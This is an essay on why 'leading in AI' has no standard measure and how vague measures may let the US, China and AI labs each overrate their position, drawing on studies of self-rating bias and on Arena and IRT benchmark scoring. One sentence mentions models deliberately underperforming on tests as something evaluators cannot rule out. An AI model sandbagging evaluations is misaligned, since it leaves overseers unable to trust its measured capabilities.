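# Ambiguity in measuring who leads in AI, and the room it leaves for optimistic bias

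## What it means to lead in AI, and the argument that vague measures feed optimism

In spring 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* said that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed". On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the frontier, the most capable models at the time.

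The Stanford institute and the government evaluators can both be right, because they measured different things. The institute compared ratings that people gave to chatbots' answers, while the evaluators compared success on technical tasks and converted the difference into time. "Leading in AI" has no standard unit, although governments and companies talk constantly of an AI race, mostly between the United States and China and among the firms that build the largest models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in America, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China). Their decisions about spending, export controls and safety depend partly on where they think they stand. If each competitor can choose its own measure, each may overestimate its position, and two rivals may both expect to win.

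A *measure* is any quantity that people use to compare actors, such as a test score or a number of chips. A *lead* is how far one actor is ahead of another on a stated measure, and a *lag* is how far the other actor is behind. Neither term means much unless the measure is stated.

### What there is to count

People who compare the two countries mostly use five measures: benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of tasks for AI models), the gap in months between the leader and the follower, compute (the processing power available for training and running models), talent, and deployment (the spread of AI through firms, armies and daily life). SAN's news explainer *The US is winning the AI race* uses nearly the same list, with investment instead of the gap in months.

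Compute, talent, money and electricity are inputs, the resources an actor has to work with. Benchmark scores and leads measured in months describe capability, or what the actor's systems can do, and deployment describes the use of those systems.

A lead in one of these does not convert into a lead in the next at any fixed rate. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) treats DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 as a sign of what a talented team can do with limited resources, so a large lead in inputs produced less capability than many people had assumed. The gap between capability and use can be even larger. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes how the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but, because it was committed to the battleship, saw the carrier almost entirely as a base for planes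 that would spot for battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier could strike on its own. Anyone who judged naval strength by counting inventions around 1918 would have put Britain ahead and misjudged the next war.

Separating measures of use from measures of inputs is a little artificial, because use also feeds back into inputs. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), points out that American laboratories earn far more revenue and spend it on engineers, including many from China.

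Rankings differ by source and by measure. Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead and gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute. A month earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Beyond its headline finding, the Stanford survey shows each country leading on some measures. According to Business Today's summary, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, American organisations built 50 major models in 2025 to China's 30 and drew more than twenty times China's disclosed private investment, though that comparison probably understates Chinese state funding. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and published 17.8% of the research papers, against 7.6% for the United States. China is also ahead on electricity, having added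 more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 to the United States' 54, according to SAN.

In the summer of 2026, CEPA, a Washington think tank, asked who was winning in AI and answered, "It depends on what you measure." Its analysts judged that the United States led in capability and capital, China in cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine in battlefield adoption, even though Ukraine builds no frontier models.

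### Leading towards what

It is hard to choose the measure that best predicts victory in AI because it is unclear what victory would be. *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay on US-China competition, contrasts AI with the Space Race, where everyone knew the goal was to land people on the Moon. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the AI race as having "no clear prize or finish line".

Which measures of AI leadership matter depends on the actor's goal, and there are at least three. An actor may want to be first to build a decisive system. Some people believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, could dominate the rest. For that goal, compute and lead time at the frontier matter most, and widespread adoption hardly matters. An actor may instead want the largest economic gain, in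 which case cost, revenue and adoption matter most and a lag of eight months may be tolerable. Or it may want military use, where the carrier story applies. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists five separate races, including a race to the bottom.

The US and Chinese governments may not share a goal. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* grants that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and AGI, but argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and about getting AI into the economy. Analysts at JPMorganChase call these "different theories of how AI competition is won", and neither has been tested yet.

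Even an actor with a settled goal has to choose a unit, and the unit can decide whether a gap appears to grow or shrink. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a stylised contest between a rich developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, and a poor one on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, so after *t* years the poor developer's effective compute has grown by a factor of aᵗ and the rich one's by bᵗ, where b > a > 1. On any measure that rises with compute towards a ceiling, such as a test score that stops at 100%, both developers approach the ceiling and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. If progress is instead measured by how many orders of magnitude the error rate has fallen (the "number of nines" in 99.9%), then under standard scaling assumptions the measure rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute,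 and the gap grows without limit, in proportion to t × log(b/a).

Two models that score 99% and 99.9% are less than one percentage point apart, but the second fails a tenth as often. Which comparison matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one software engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, and another who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. The choice of developer soon stops mattering to the first engineer but always matters to the second. The theorem compares rich and poor developers over the long run, so it does not forecast the US-China gap, but it shows that "the gap is closing" and "the gap is widening" can both describe the same pair of models.

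### Ambiguity, uncertainty and three kinds of confidence

*Ambiguity* here means a lack of agreement on which measure counts, while *uncertainty* means not knowing a measure's value. The two are easy to confuse, and they have different remedies.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list things that an American government would need to find out in order to know its lead: how many chips Chinese factories can make and smugglers can bring in, whether developers let their models underperform on tests on purpose, whether secret projects exist. All of that is uncertainty, and spies, inspectors or better tests could reduce it. The policy researcher Lennart Heim had the same trouble in mind when he told Ostrovsky that the best measures are "the numbers we don't have". But suppose that both governments opened their books tomorrow. The United States might still have seven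 times the compute and China the cheaper models, and nobody could read off from the books who was ahead. That remainder is ambiguity. (Decision theorists use the same word for gambles with unknown odds, such as a draw from an urn whose mix of red and black balls nobody has disclosed. In the vocabulary used here, that is a case of uncertainty.)

*Optimistic bias* is a sincere belief that one's own position is better than the evidence supports. A laboratory head has it if she turns down a merger because she privately expects to be first, when the evidence supports only a one in five chance. Public boasting is different. A president who proclaims that "we are leading China, and all others" may be talking to voters, and we can't infer his beliefs from his words alone. People can also have an interest in sounding pessimistic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes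 executives warning the government that America risked falling behind. Some disagreement is also reasonable. A general who counts drones at the front and a finance minister who counts sales can rank the same two countries in opposite orders without either being wrong.

*Mutual optimism* occurs when rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If one side puts its chance at 70% and the other at 60%, and at most one can win, at least one estimate is too high, even if no outsider can tell which. Adding the estimates reveals this error only if both sides are estimating the same event. An American official who is 70% sure of reaching AGI first and a Chinese official who is 60% sure of the widest industrial adoption do not contradict each other.

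### The argument

With the terms in place, the claim breaks into six steps:

1. Several measures of a lead in AI are defensible.
2. These measures rank the same actors differently.
3. No agreed goal or theory fixes their weights.
4. Actors lean towards the weights that favour them.
5. They believe the result.
6. So rivals' beliefs about their positions diverge, and each overrates its chance of winning.

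*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contains the closest published version of this argument. It says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Different parties will therefore judge the balance of power differently, and two sides might go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, whose 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war is the standard reference on how states come to fight when a bargain would leave both better off. The passage relies more on uncertainty than on ambiguity, and it moves from differing conclusions to mutual confidence without steps 4 and 5. Imprecision by itself should produce as many pessimistic rivals as optimistic ones, so something else has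 to bias the errors toward optimism.

An actor that would accept a guaranteed share of the gains if it thought the contest was even may race if it expects to win. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side loses 10 by racing, and the actor is offered a guaranteed half of the prize. If it puts its chance of winning at 50%, it expects 40 from racing, so it accepts the 50. At 70%, it expects 60, so it races.

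Some evidence complicates this argument. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier contest experiments in which participants often took greater risks when their probability of winning was low, so pessimism can drive a race as well as confidence. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are close to parity and fear the rival's advantage more than catastrophe, both race. But confidence in a lead can also encourage restraint in the model. When one state is well ahead and the cost of catastrophe is high enough, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard may race to catch up.

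The model does not refute the simpler point about bargains, because a state that pauses in it is guaranteed nothing. Near parity, a state races because it fears the other side will not pause, and a guaranteed share would remove that fear. So optimism does harm mainly when a state rejects a trustworthy bargain, and it matters less where no such bargain exists. Roussel and colleagues also combine compute, research progress and GDP into a single "capability gap" that determines each side's odds. This is a normal simplification, but it assumes that steps 1 to 3 are false.

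### What would have to be true

Steps 1 to 3, which are claims about measurement, already look fairly solid. Step 1 requires each measure to track something that an informed person could want, and step 2 requires figures for the same actors at about the same date. The comparisons above supply a good deal of both. Step 3 would fail if one measure predicted economic or military results much better than the others, but nobody seems to have shown that. On deployment alone, CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that measures of digital capability bring in "contradictory theories of what diffusion is".

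Step 4 is a claim about people, so testing it requires experiments that vary only the vagueness of the standard while the facts stay fixed, and a record of which measures real actors choose. There are hints of how actors choose. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI found eight. CAISI may have a stake too, since NIST, the agency that houses it, counts it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But a company that picks flattering tests for a launch may know that they flatter. Step 5 therefore needs evidence from places where self-deception has consequences: internal forecasts, budgets, bets, and eventually archives.

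Step 6 has two gaps. First, both sides could be too pessimistic about their positions, each focusing on the measure where it trails, as defence planners sometimes do. Second, believing one is ahead today is different from estimating one's chance of winning. Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that present advantages, themselves uncertain, offer little assurance of future superiority. An actor could accept that, think itself well ahead, and still put its chance of winning at 50%. Directly proving mutual optimism would require both sides' privately stated probabilities for the same event.

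## How a vague standard lets people rate themselves too highly

The claim that actors lean towards the measures that favour them comes from psychology, where it was first proposed to explain why most people think they are better than most others. In 1976–77, the College Board, which runs the main American university entrance test, surveyed a million high-school students. In leadership, 70% rated themselves above average and 2% below. In athletic ability, 60% put themselves above the median and 6% below it. The ratings were most lopsided for getting along with others, where nobody rated themselves below average, 60% put themselves in the top tenth, and 25% put themselves in the top hundredth.

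Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989, reprinted in 2002), cite these figures and explain them as follows. "Leadership" can mean giving speeches, planning ahead or keeping a quarrelsome group together. A student who does one of these well can treat it as the definition and rate herself highly without believing anything false about her own behaviour. If inflated ratings arise this way, they should shrink as the trait is defined more precisely.

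### Vague traits and imposed criteria

The more kinds of behaviour a trait could describe, the more participants in the 1989 experiments flattered themselves on it. "Sensitive" can describe many kinds of behaviour, while "punctual" describes few. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman later wrote in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (1995) that people show no discernible bias when they have little freedom to choose the criteria, as with punctuality. Richard Felson had reported something similar in 1981 after comparing athletes' ratings of their own speed with their ratings of their "football sense".

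Sensitivity and punctuality differ in other ways too, so comparing traits can't show that vagueness causes the higher self-ratings. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg therefore also kept the trait the same and varied the criteria. The economists Santos-Pinto and Sobel describe the design in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (2005). Some participants received a list of six attributes to define a trait from, others received four or two, and a control group received no list. The more restrictive the list, the less participants tended to place themselves above the median. They also rated themselves lower when they had to use someone else's list than when they used their own.

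Of the experiments in this literature, this one comes closest to testing whether vagueness itself raises self-ratings. A shorter list doesn't make a person less sensitive, so the change in her rating must come from the standard. The lower rating may still be inaccurate, because nobody measured how sensitive the participants were, and a stranger's list may leave out things a person is good at.

Across five studies, *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995) found that people who rated themselves differently on a trait also tended to associate different behaviours with it. If one person calls themselves "dominant" and another doesn't, they may mean different things by the word.

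### Definitions that shift under pressure

People may have settled on their definitions long before taking part in a study. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman tested whether people also invent them on the spot to protect their self-esteem. They told 32 Cornell undergraduates that they would take part in a role play about therapy, and had them draw cards that made half of them therapists and half observers. While they waited, all the students read about Beth, a successful therapist who was the youngest child in her family, stood about five foot eleven, had good marks and had led student activities. They rated how much each attribute had helped her succeed, then reported which ones they shared.

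Students who expected to play the therapist gave 0.47 of a standard deviation more weight to the attributes they shared with Beth than to the ones they lacked. Observers showed no such pattern.

In a second experiment, 24 students took a word test that supposedly measured an ability law, medical and graduate schools would soon test in applicants. Half got an easy version and learned that they were in the top 15% nationally, and half got a hard version and learned that they were in the bottom 30%. They then filled in an apparently unrelated questionnaire about why a couple had stayed married for 25 years. After failing, students thought that the attributes they shared with the married person had mattered more, by 0.67 of a standard deviation. Among those who had succeeded, the difference was a negligible 0.11.

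The students might have adjusted their descriptions of themselves to match their theories of success, so in a third experiment 20 students described their personalities a week or two before coming to the laboratory. Those who then failed the test judged strangers with personalities like their own more favourably than strangers unlike them, while those who succeeded showed no such preference.

Because the students drew their cards at random, differences in upbringing or training can't explain why only the therapists favoured their own attributes. But the three experiments had 76 participants between them, and the key comparisons were only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A larger recent study of a related question, *Self-serving bias in moral character evaluations* (Vonasch and Tookey, 2024), found a similar bias. Its two experiments, with 669 people, manipulated which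 traits participants believed they had. Participants attached more moral value to the traits they thought were theirs.

If the pattern carries over to competition between countries or companies, one that has just lost on somebody else's test is the most likely to redefine success, since a comfortable leader has less reason to.

### Drivers who expect others to disagree

People who define a skill in a way that flatters them may still know that others define it differently. Roy and Liersch (2013), in *I am a better driver than you think*, asked students at the University of California, San Diego, to rate their driving as a percentile and then to guess how others would rate it. In the first experiment, 88 students on average put themselves at the 70th percentile and expected others to put them at the 65th.

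The students also ranked seven driving skills, such as alertness, braking and signalling, by importance, and rated themselves on each. They gave themselves about 81 out of 100 on the skill they ranked most important and 63 on the least important. When Roy and Liersch reordered the same self-ratings by how important the students thought other people considered each skill, the gap shrank, with 76 for the most important skill and 72 for the least. The students therefore rated themselves somewhat higher by their own standards than by those they attributed to other people.

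The third experiment is the most useful for the argument about AI because Roy and Liersch tried to remove the vagueness altogether. They divided 304 students into three groups. The first group rated its driving as before. The second first read a ten-point description of good driving from the US National Safety Council. The third read the same description and was told to base its ratings on it.

| Group | Own rating | Rating expected from others |
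|---|---|---|
| No definition | 72.4 | 67.0 |
| Read the definition | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Told to use the definition | 69.3 | 68.0 |

Reading an expert standard had almost no effect by itself, as students kept using their own definitions. Telling them to use the expert standard closed most of the gap between the two ratings, mainly by making them expect agreement. Their ratings of themselves fell by only about three points, which was not statistically significant.

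That result is weaker than some popular accounts suggest. In *How to Remedy "Better-than-Average" Effects*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Don Moore writes that clarifying the standards "makes an enormous difference", and cites a study in which drivers' claims of superiority fell substantially once they rated specific skills. The seven skills he lists match the ones in Roy and Liersch's work. But in their second experiment, which compared general with specific ratings, self-ratings only went from 66.6 to 63.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Moore's own research supports his claim better. In it, people who claimed to be more intelligent than others stopped overclaiming when he asked how they had done on an intelligence test they had just taken. A test with a score may be a much clearer standard than "alertness" or a ten-point list.

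Other researchers, including Hayes and Dunning in 1997, had linked inflated self-ratings to private definitions, but Roy and Liersch also found limits to that explanation. The San Diego students expected to rank above average even by other people's definitions, usually around the 60th percentile or higher. Some of these expectations may have been accurate, since nobody tested the students' driving.

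### Mostly above average, and mostly right

Several economists question the assumption made so far, that people who rate themselves highly are making a mistake. Suppose that 50 of 100 new drivers are good and never crash, while the other 50 are bad and ten of them crash in their first years. The ten who crash learn that they are bad. Of the 90 who don't, 50 are good, so each can reasonably put their own chance of being good at about 56%. So 90 of the 100 drivers can think they are probably in the better half without misreading the evidence.

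Benoît and Dubra make the general case in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that a majority claiming to be above average does not by itself prove that anyone is irrational. The best-known figure in the field, cited by Moore, comes from the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson, who found in 1981 that 93% of a group of American drivers placed themselves in the top half for skill. If drivers meant only that they were more likely than not to be in the top half, 93% of them could each put their chance at 53%, and the other 7% at 10%. The average would then be 50%, as it should be, since half of drivers are in the top half.

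However, careful reasoning from shared evidence can't produce the College Board figures if everybody means the same thing by getting along with others. Only 1% of students can be in the top 1%, so students' estimates of their chances of being there must average 1% if they are accurate. If a quarter of students each think they are more likely than not to be in the top 1%, the average is at least 12.5%.

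People may disagree about what makes someone good at a task, as they do in Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model. A city driver values parking, while a driver in a cold climate values control on icy roads. Each practises the skills she values and then judges everyone, including herself, by her own standard.

Among people who share your formula, rankings are accurate, and exactly a tenth of them are in the top tenth. People with other formulas spent their effort on other skills, so they score lower by your formula than people who share it and started with the same advantages. Your rank in the whole population is therefore at least as high as your rank among people who share your formula. Since this holds for everyone, more than a tenth of the population correctly place themselves in the top tenth by their own formulas, and the same goes for any other fraction. If everyone starts with identical resources,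 everyone correctly thinks he is the best by his own formula.

Santos-Pinto and Sobel also work out a special case in which ability is a weighted sum of skills with diminishing returns:

ability = λ₁k₁^ρ + λ₂k₂^ρ + … + λₙkₙ^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are skill levels, which must add up to a fixed budget, and the λs are the weights a person puts on them. The best plan is to give each skill a share of the budget proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ). For example, suppose there are three skills, ρ = ½, and two people have equal budgets. One weights the skills 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other weights them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each puts about 82% of the budget into their favourite skill and 9% into each of the others. Each would regard the other as an equal only if the other had started with about two and a half times the budget.

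The effect grows when people disagree more about the weights and, under further assumptions, when more skills could count. The model reproduces what psychologists found with vague traits, even though nobody in it deceives themselves. It assumes that people judge others by their own formula, which Santos-Pinto and Sobel admit they do not explain. It also assumes that people have this formula before they invest in skills.

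*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that choice alone can produce optimism, because people tend to choose the options they have overrated. Imagine a laboratory choosing between two research plans, each with a true 50% chance of success. It misjudges each plan by 20 points, up or down with equal odds, so it estimates each plan's chance at either 70% or 30%. The laboratory picks the plan with the higher estimate. In three cases out of four, at least one plan is rated at 70%, so the estimate for the chosen plan averages 60%. With ten plans to choose from, the estimate for the chosen plan is almost always 70%.

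A laboratory that knew how noisy its judgements were would adjust them downward. The agents in Van den Steen's model don't make this adjustment, because they start from different beliefs and each assumes its own are correct. Each expects to outperform the others and thinks the others overrate their chances.

This matters more for mutual optimism than the driving model does, because here the rivals can share a goal. Two laboratories may each put their chance of reaching it first at 60%, even if neither has reasoned badly from its starting assumptions.

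### Two actors and three measures

Two rivals can each come out ahead just by weighting the same measures differently. Suppose actor A scores 80, 60 and 40 on three measures, and actor B scores 40, 60 and 80. Each puts a weight of 0.6 on its best measure and 0.2 on each of the others.

| Weights on the three measures | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (A's choice) | 68 | 52 |
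| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (B's choice) | 52 | 68 |
| One third each | 60 | 60 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 61 | 59 |

Each actor leads by 68 to 52 under its own weights, and the two tie under equal weights. Neither has got any of the scores wrong. A's lead over B is always 40 times the difference between the weights on the first and third measures, so A leads whenever the first has more weight than the third. This is true even of weights that would look fair in a report, such as those in the last row of the table.

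If B had scored 70, 50 and 30, however, it would trail on every measure, and no positive weights could put it ahead. The choice of weights can change who leads only when each side is ahead on some measure. This is true of the United States, which has more compute, and China, which has more electricity.

The same numbers in the table could result from two different histories of how the weights were chosen. In one, A's founders decided years ago that the first measure mattered most and invested in it, which is why A scores 80 on it, while B made the opposite choice. This is specialisation. In the other, both actors collected their scores with no theory of what mattered and decided what counted only after seeing the results, which is self-serving choice. Santos-Pinto and Sobel make the same point about their model, which gives the same basic result if people's skills are fixed and they choose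 the formula afterwards to suit them.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people acquired a skill because they thought it important or came to think it important because they had it. Dunning and two colleagues found in 1991 that people who have a skill tend to call it important, but as Santos-Pinto and Sobel note, this finding doesn't show which came first.

### Evidence that would separate specialisation from self-flattery

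The most direct evidence is a dated record of how much weight A gave each measure. If A wrote down the weights before the results came in and budgeted accordingly, specialisation is the better explanation. Self-serving choice is the better explanation if A changed the weights after the scores changed, and always in its own favour. Changing them isn't damning on its own, since people learn what matters as they go, but if A is learning honestly, it should sometimes adopt a measure that makes it look worse.

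Santos-Pinto and Sobel suggest other tests, including one that uses attributes nobody can change. Basketball players can improve their free throws with practice, but not their height. If tall players value height more than short players do, they can't have become tall by training for what they valued, so they have probably fitted the standard to themselves.

Another test gives people identical starting skills. If they choose standards to fit those skills, claims of superiority should disappear. If they instead develop the skills they value, everyone still ends up superior by their own standard. The two accounts also differ on criteria that people had already called unimportant. People who specialised should rate themselves low on those criteria, perhaps below average, while people who keep adjusting the standard should go on rating themselves highly.

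The evidence suggests that both happen. Self-ratings fell when people had to use someone else's list, as the investment model predicts. Santos-Pinto and Sobel also cite a study in which drivers with one month's experience rated themselves below average, those with a year's experience rated themselves above average, and those with three years' rated themselves higher still. That is what one would expect if people gradually get better at their own kind of driving. But an investment made years earlier can't explain the Cornell experiments, where a card drawn at random or a rigged test was enough to change what students thought success required.

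### Do people believe their own ratings?

People who rate themselves highly in a questionnaire may not really believe the rating, and the evidence from studies that put money at stake is mixed. Moore writes that paying people for accuracy did little to reduce false claims of superiority. Santos-Pinto and Sobel review several experiments in which people chose between betting on their own test performance and betting on a random draw, and report that monetary payments significantly reduced overrating.

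Dunning's review chapter *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes a clearer case, in which a researcher named Ferraro offered students insurance before their final exam. One policy cost 10 exam points and gave back 20 if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. Another cost 4 points and gave back 8 if the student finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The first policy covered twice as many people and offered a larger profit, yet twice as many students bought the second. More than 80% of those who bought the second finished in the bottom half and got nothing. They had risked exam points on a false belief about themselves, which is good evidence that they held it.

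Roy and Liersch's drivers were less committed to their own ratings. In the last experiment, 44 of 80 students expected others to rate their driving lower than they rated it themselves. Only 20 of those 44 said that their own rating alone was correct, and most of the rest thought both ratings could be valid. This weakens the argument about rivals, because a general who knows that his lead depends on his definition has less reason to feel sure of victory.

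### Vagueness is only part of it

Some people overrate themselves even on very clear measures. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a 2024 study by Heck and colleagues, which found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite precise, public and continuous feedback about their strength. These players can't rely on a private definition of chess skill, so something besides ambiguity must contribute to their overconfidence.

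Even when scores are clear, people can dispute what they mean. *Self-Other Biases in Judgments of Ambiguous Performance and Corresponding Ability* (Klein and Buckingham, 2002) reviewed research on how people handle unclear evidence about themselves and others. It found that people readily admit to having done worse than someone else but play down what the result shows about their real ability. A company that loses on a benchmark could likewise accept the score but dispute what the benchmark measures.

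People can also underrate themselves when the standard is vague. In 1999, Justin Kruger asked students to compare themselves with their peers on easy abilities, such as using a computer mouse and riding a bicycle, and on hard ones, such as juggling, chess and programming. They overrated themselves on the easy abilities and underrated themselves on the hard ones. Santos-Pinto and Sobel point out that the students considered the hard abilities more ambiguous. If vagueness always led to optimism, the students should have overrated themselves most on those. Building the world's best AI model is extremely hard, so this finding gives some reason to expect the people attempting it to be too pessimistic.

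### From people to companies and states

There is little direct evidence on organisations. Nobody seems to have repeated the list experiment on them, for instance by giving some boards of directors two criteria of success and others six, then comparing how highly the boards rated their firms. The existing work is either theoretical or about individuals inside firms.

The best-known findings concern chief executives. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) summarises work by Malmendier and Tate, who found that the heads of large American companies generally overestimate their ability to raise the share price and therefore hold their stock options for too long. They risk their own money on this belief, so it is probably sincere. But a share price is a very clear measure, so this finding, like the chess study, shows overconfidence without showing that vagueness causes it. *Subjective Evaluation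 Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) argues that overconfidence can easily arise in workplaces that lack objective measures of performance. It bases this claim on the same 1981 and 1989 experiments, so it adds a model but no new evidence.

In 1999, Camerer and Lovallo ran a laboratory game that came a little closer to the situation of rival firms. Players decided whether to enter a contest in which their rank determined their winnings. More of them entered when rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance. Camerer and Lovallo argued that players overlooked how a contest of skill attracts other people who think they are skilled. A company would make the same mistake if it compared itself with the average developer when its real rivals are the few still competing.

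Organisations have some defences that a lone driver lacks. According to *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of the research, other people sometimes predict a person's performance better than the person does, and people in a large organisation have many colleagues who can assess them. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported Dunning's advice that chief executives hire independent consultants for an unbiased view. Feedback also helps. Roy and Liersch note that weather forecasters' confidence matches their accuracy very well, presumably because they can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. People forecasting who will win an AI race don't get that kind of repeated feedback.

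Scrutiny alone may also fail to make self-ratings more accurate. Dunning's chapter describes an experiment that told participants a professor would interview them about their test answers, yet their estimates of how well they had done became no more accurate. Teaching helped more. After a 20-minute lesson in logic, the weakest performers on a reasoning test lowered their ratings of their own results by 19 percentile points. This suggests that an AI company's reviewers need to understand the tests as well as have the authority to ask questions. They also need to be free to criticize bluntly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self*, Dunning lists the difficulty of giving honest criticism at work among the barriers to self-knowledge, and adds that the excellence people strive for is often ill-defined.

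Some organisations would rather not correct people's inflated opinions of themselves. Santos Pinto (2022) shows in a model of tournaments, where workers compete for prizes such as promotion, that a firm can often profit from workers' overconfidence if it sets the prizes well. Investors might likewise prefer a founder who is sure of winning. Selection can also make overconfidence more common among founders. Many people consider starting an AI laboratory, and if Van den Steen is right about choice, those who go ahead are disproportionately the ones who overrated their chances.

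Rival departments could cancel out each other's biases if they were the same size, but organisations hire for what they already do well. Suppose that A averages the weights its staff use, counting each employee equally. If half the staff work on the measure where A is strong and use A's weights, while the other half work where A is weak and use B's, the average weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the two actors tie at 60. If three quarters work on A's strong measure, the average weights become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and A leads by 64 to 56.

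## Benchmark scores: which tests, which settings and whose numbers

Stanford HAI based its finding that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford reported the 39-point difference as an American lead of 2.7%.

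### What 39 points on Arena mean

A visitor to Arena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Arena then looks for the ratings that best reproduce all the votes, using the formula behind Elo ratings in chess. If one model is d points above another, its expected share of the votes, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models have equal ratings, voters should prefer each one's answer 50% of the time. A 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of ten to one. The American model leads by 39 points, so voters should prefer its answer to the Chinese model's 56% of the time.

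The 2.7% has no such meaning, because only differences between ratings enter the formula. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every rating without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the same 39-point lead would be 8.4%. If Arena subtracted 1,400 points, it would be 61%.

Even on the existing scale, a percentage lead depends on which model's rating one divides by. Stanford gives the best closed model a 49-point lead over the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). It reports this lead as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in the main text. Dividing 49 by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower rating gives 3.4%.

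Some press coverage mixed units. The Next Web (2026) set the 2.7% beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. Those older gaps are differences in test scores, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how far China has caught up. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, made a fairer comparison by using Arena points for both dates. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By the formula, voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. A fall from 85% to 56% is large, so China has caught up a long way in producing answers that people like.

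But a 56% share of the votes can hide a big difference on hard questions. Suppose four questions in five are so easy that both models answer them well and voters split evenly. If the stronger model wins 80% of the votes on the remaining fifth, its overall share is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. Someone who wants help with recipes and letters could reasonably call the models equal, while someone who asks only hard questions would see a wide gap.

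### Scoring models like students in an exam

Evaluators who want to know whether a model can do a task, rather than whether people like its answers, can use almost the same equation with tasks in place of opponents. Psychologists developed the method, item response theory (IRT), for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, treats models as the students and gives the probability that model i solves task j as

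pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds, as on Arena, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. But CAISI's odds are those of solving a task, so 39 points on its scale and 39 points on Arena measure different things.

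The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability on every task. A model that is very good at algebra and poor at hacking gets a θ somewhere in between, which predicts neither result well. The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well.

Item response theory was built for testing people and may not suit AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, while an exam board can use many thousands of students.

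The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, it combines about 40 benchmarks on one scale, using a model similar in spirit to IRT. This helps because few pairs of models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. If an old model and a new one share no benchmark, a third model tested on some of each one's benchmarks can still link them. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a percentage difference between ECI scores means as little as one between Arena ratings.

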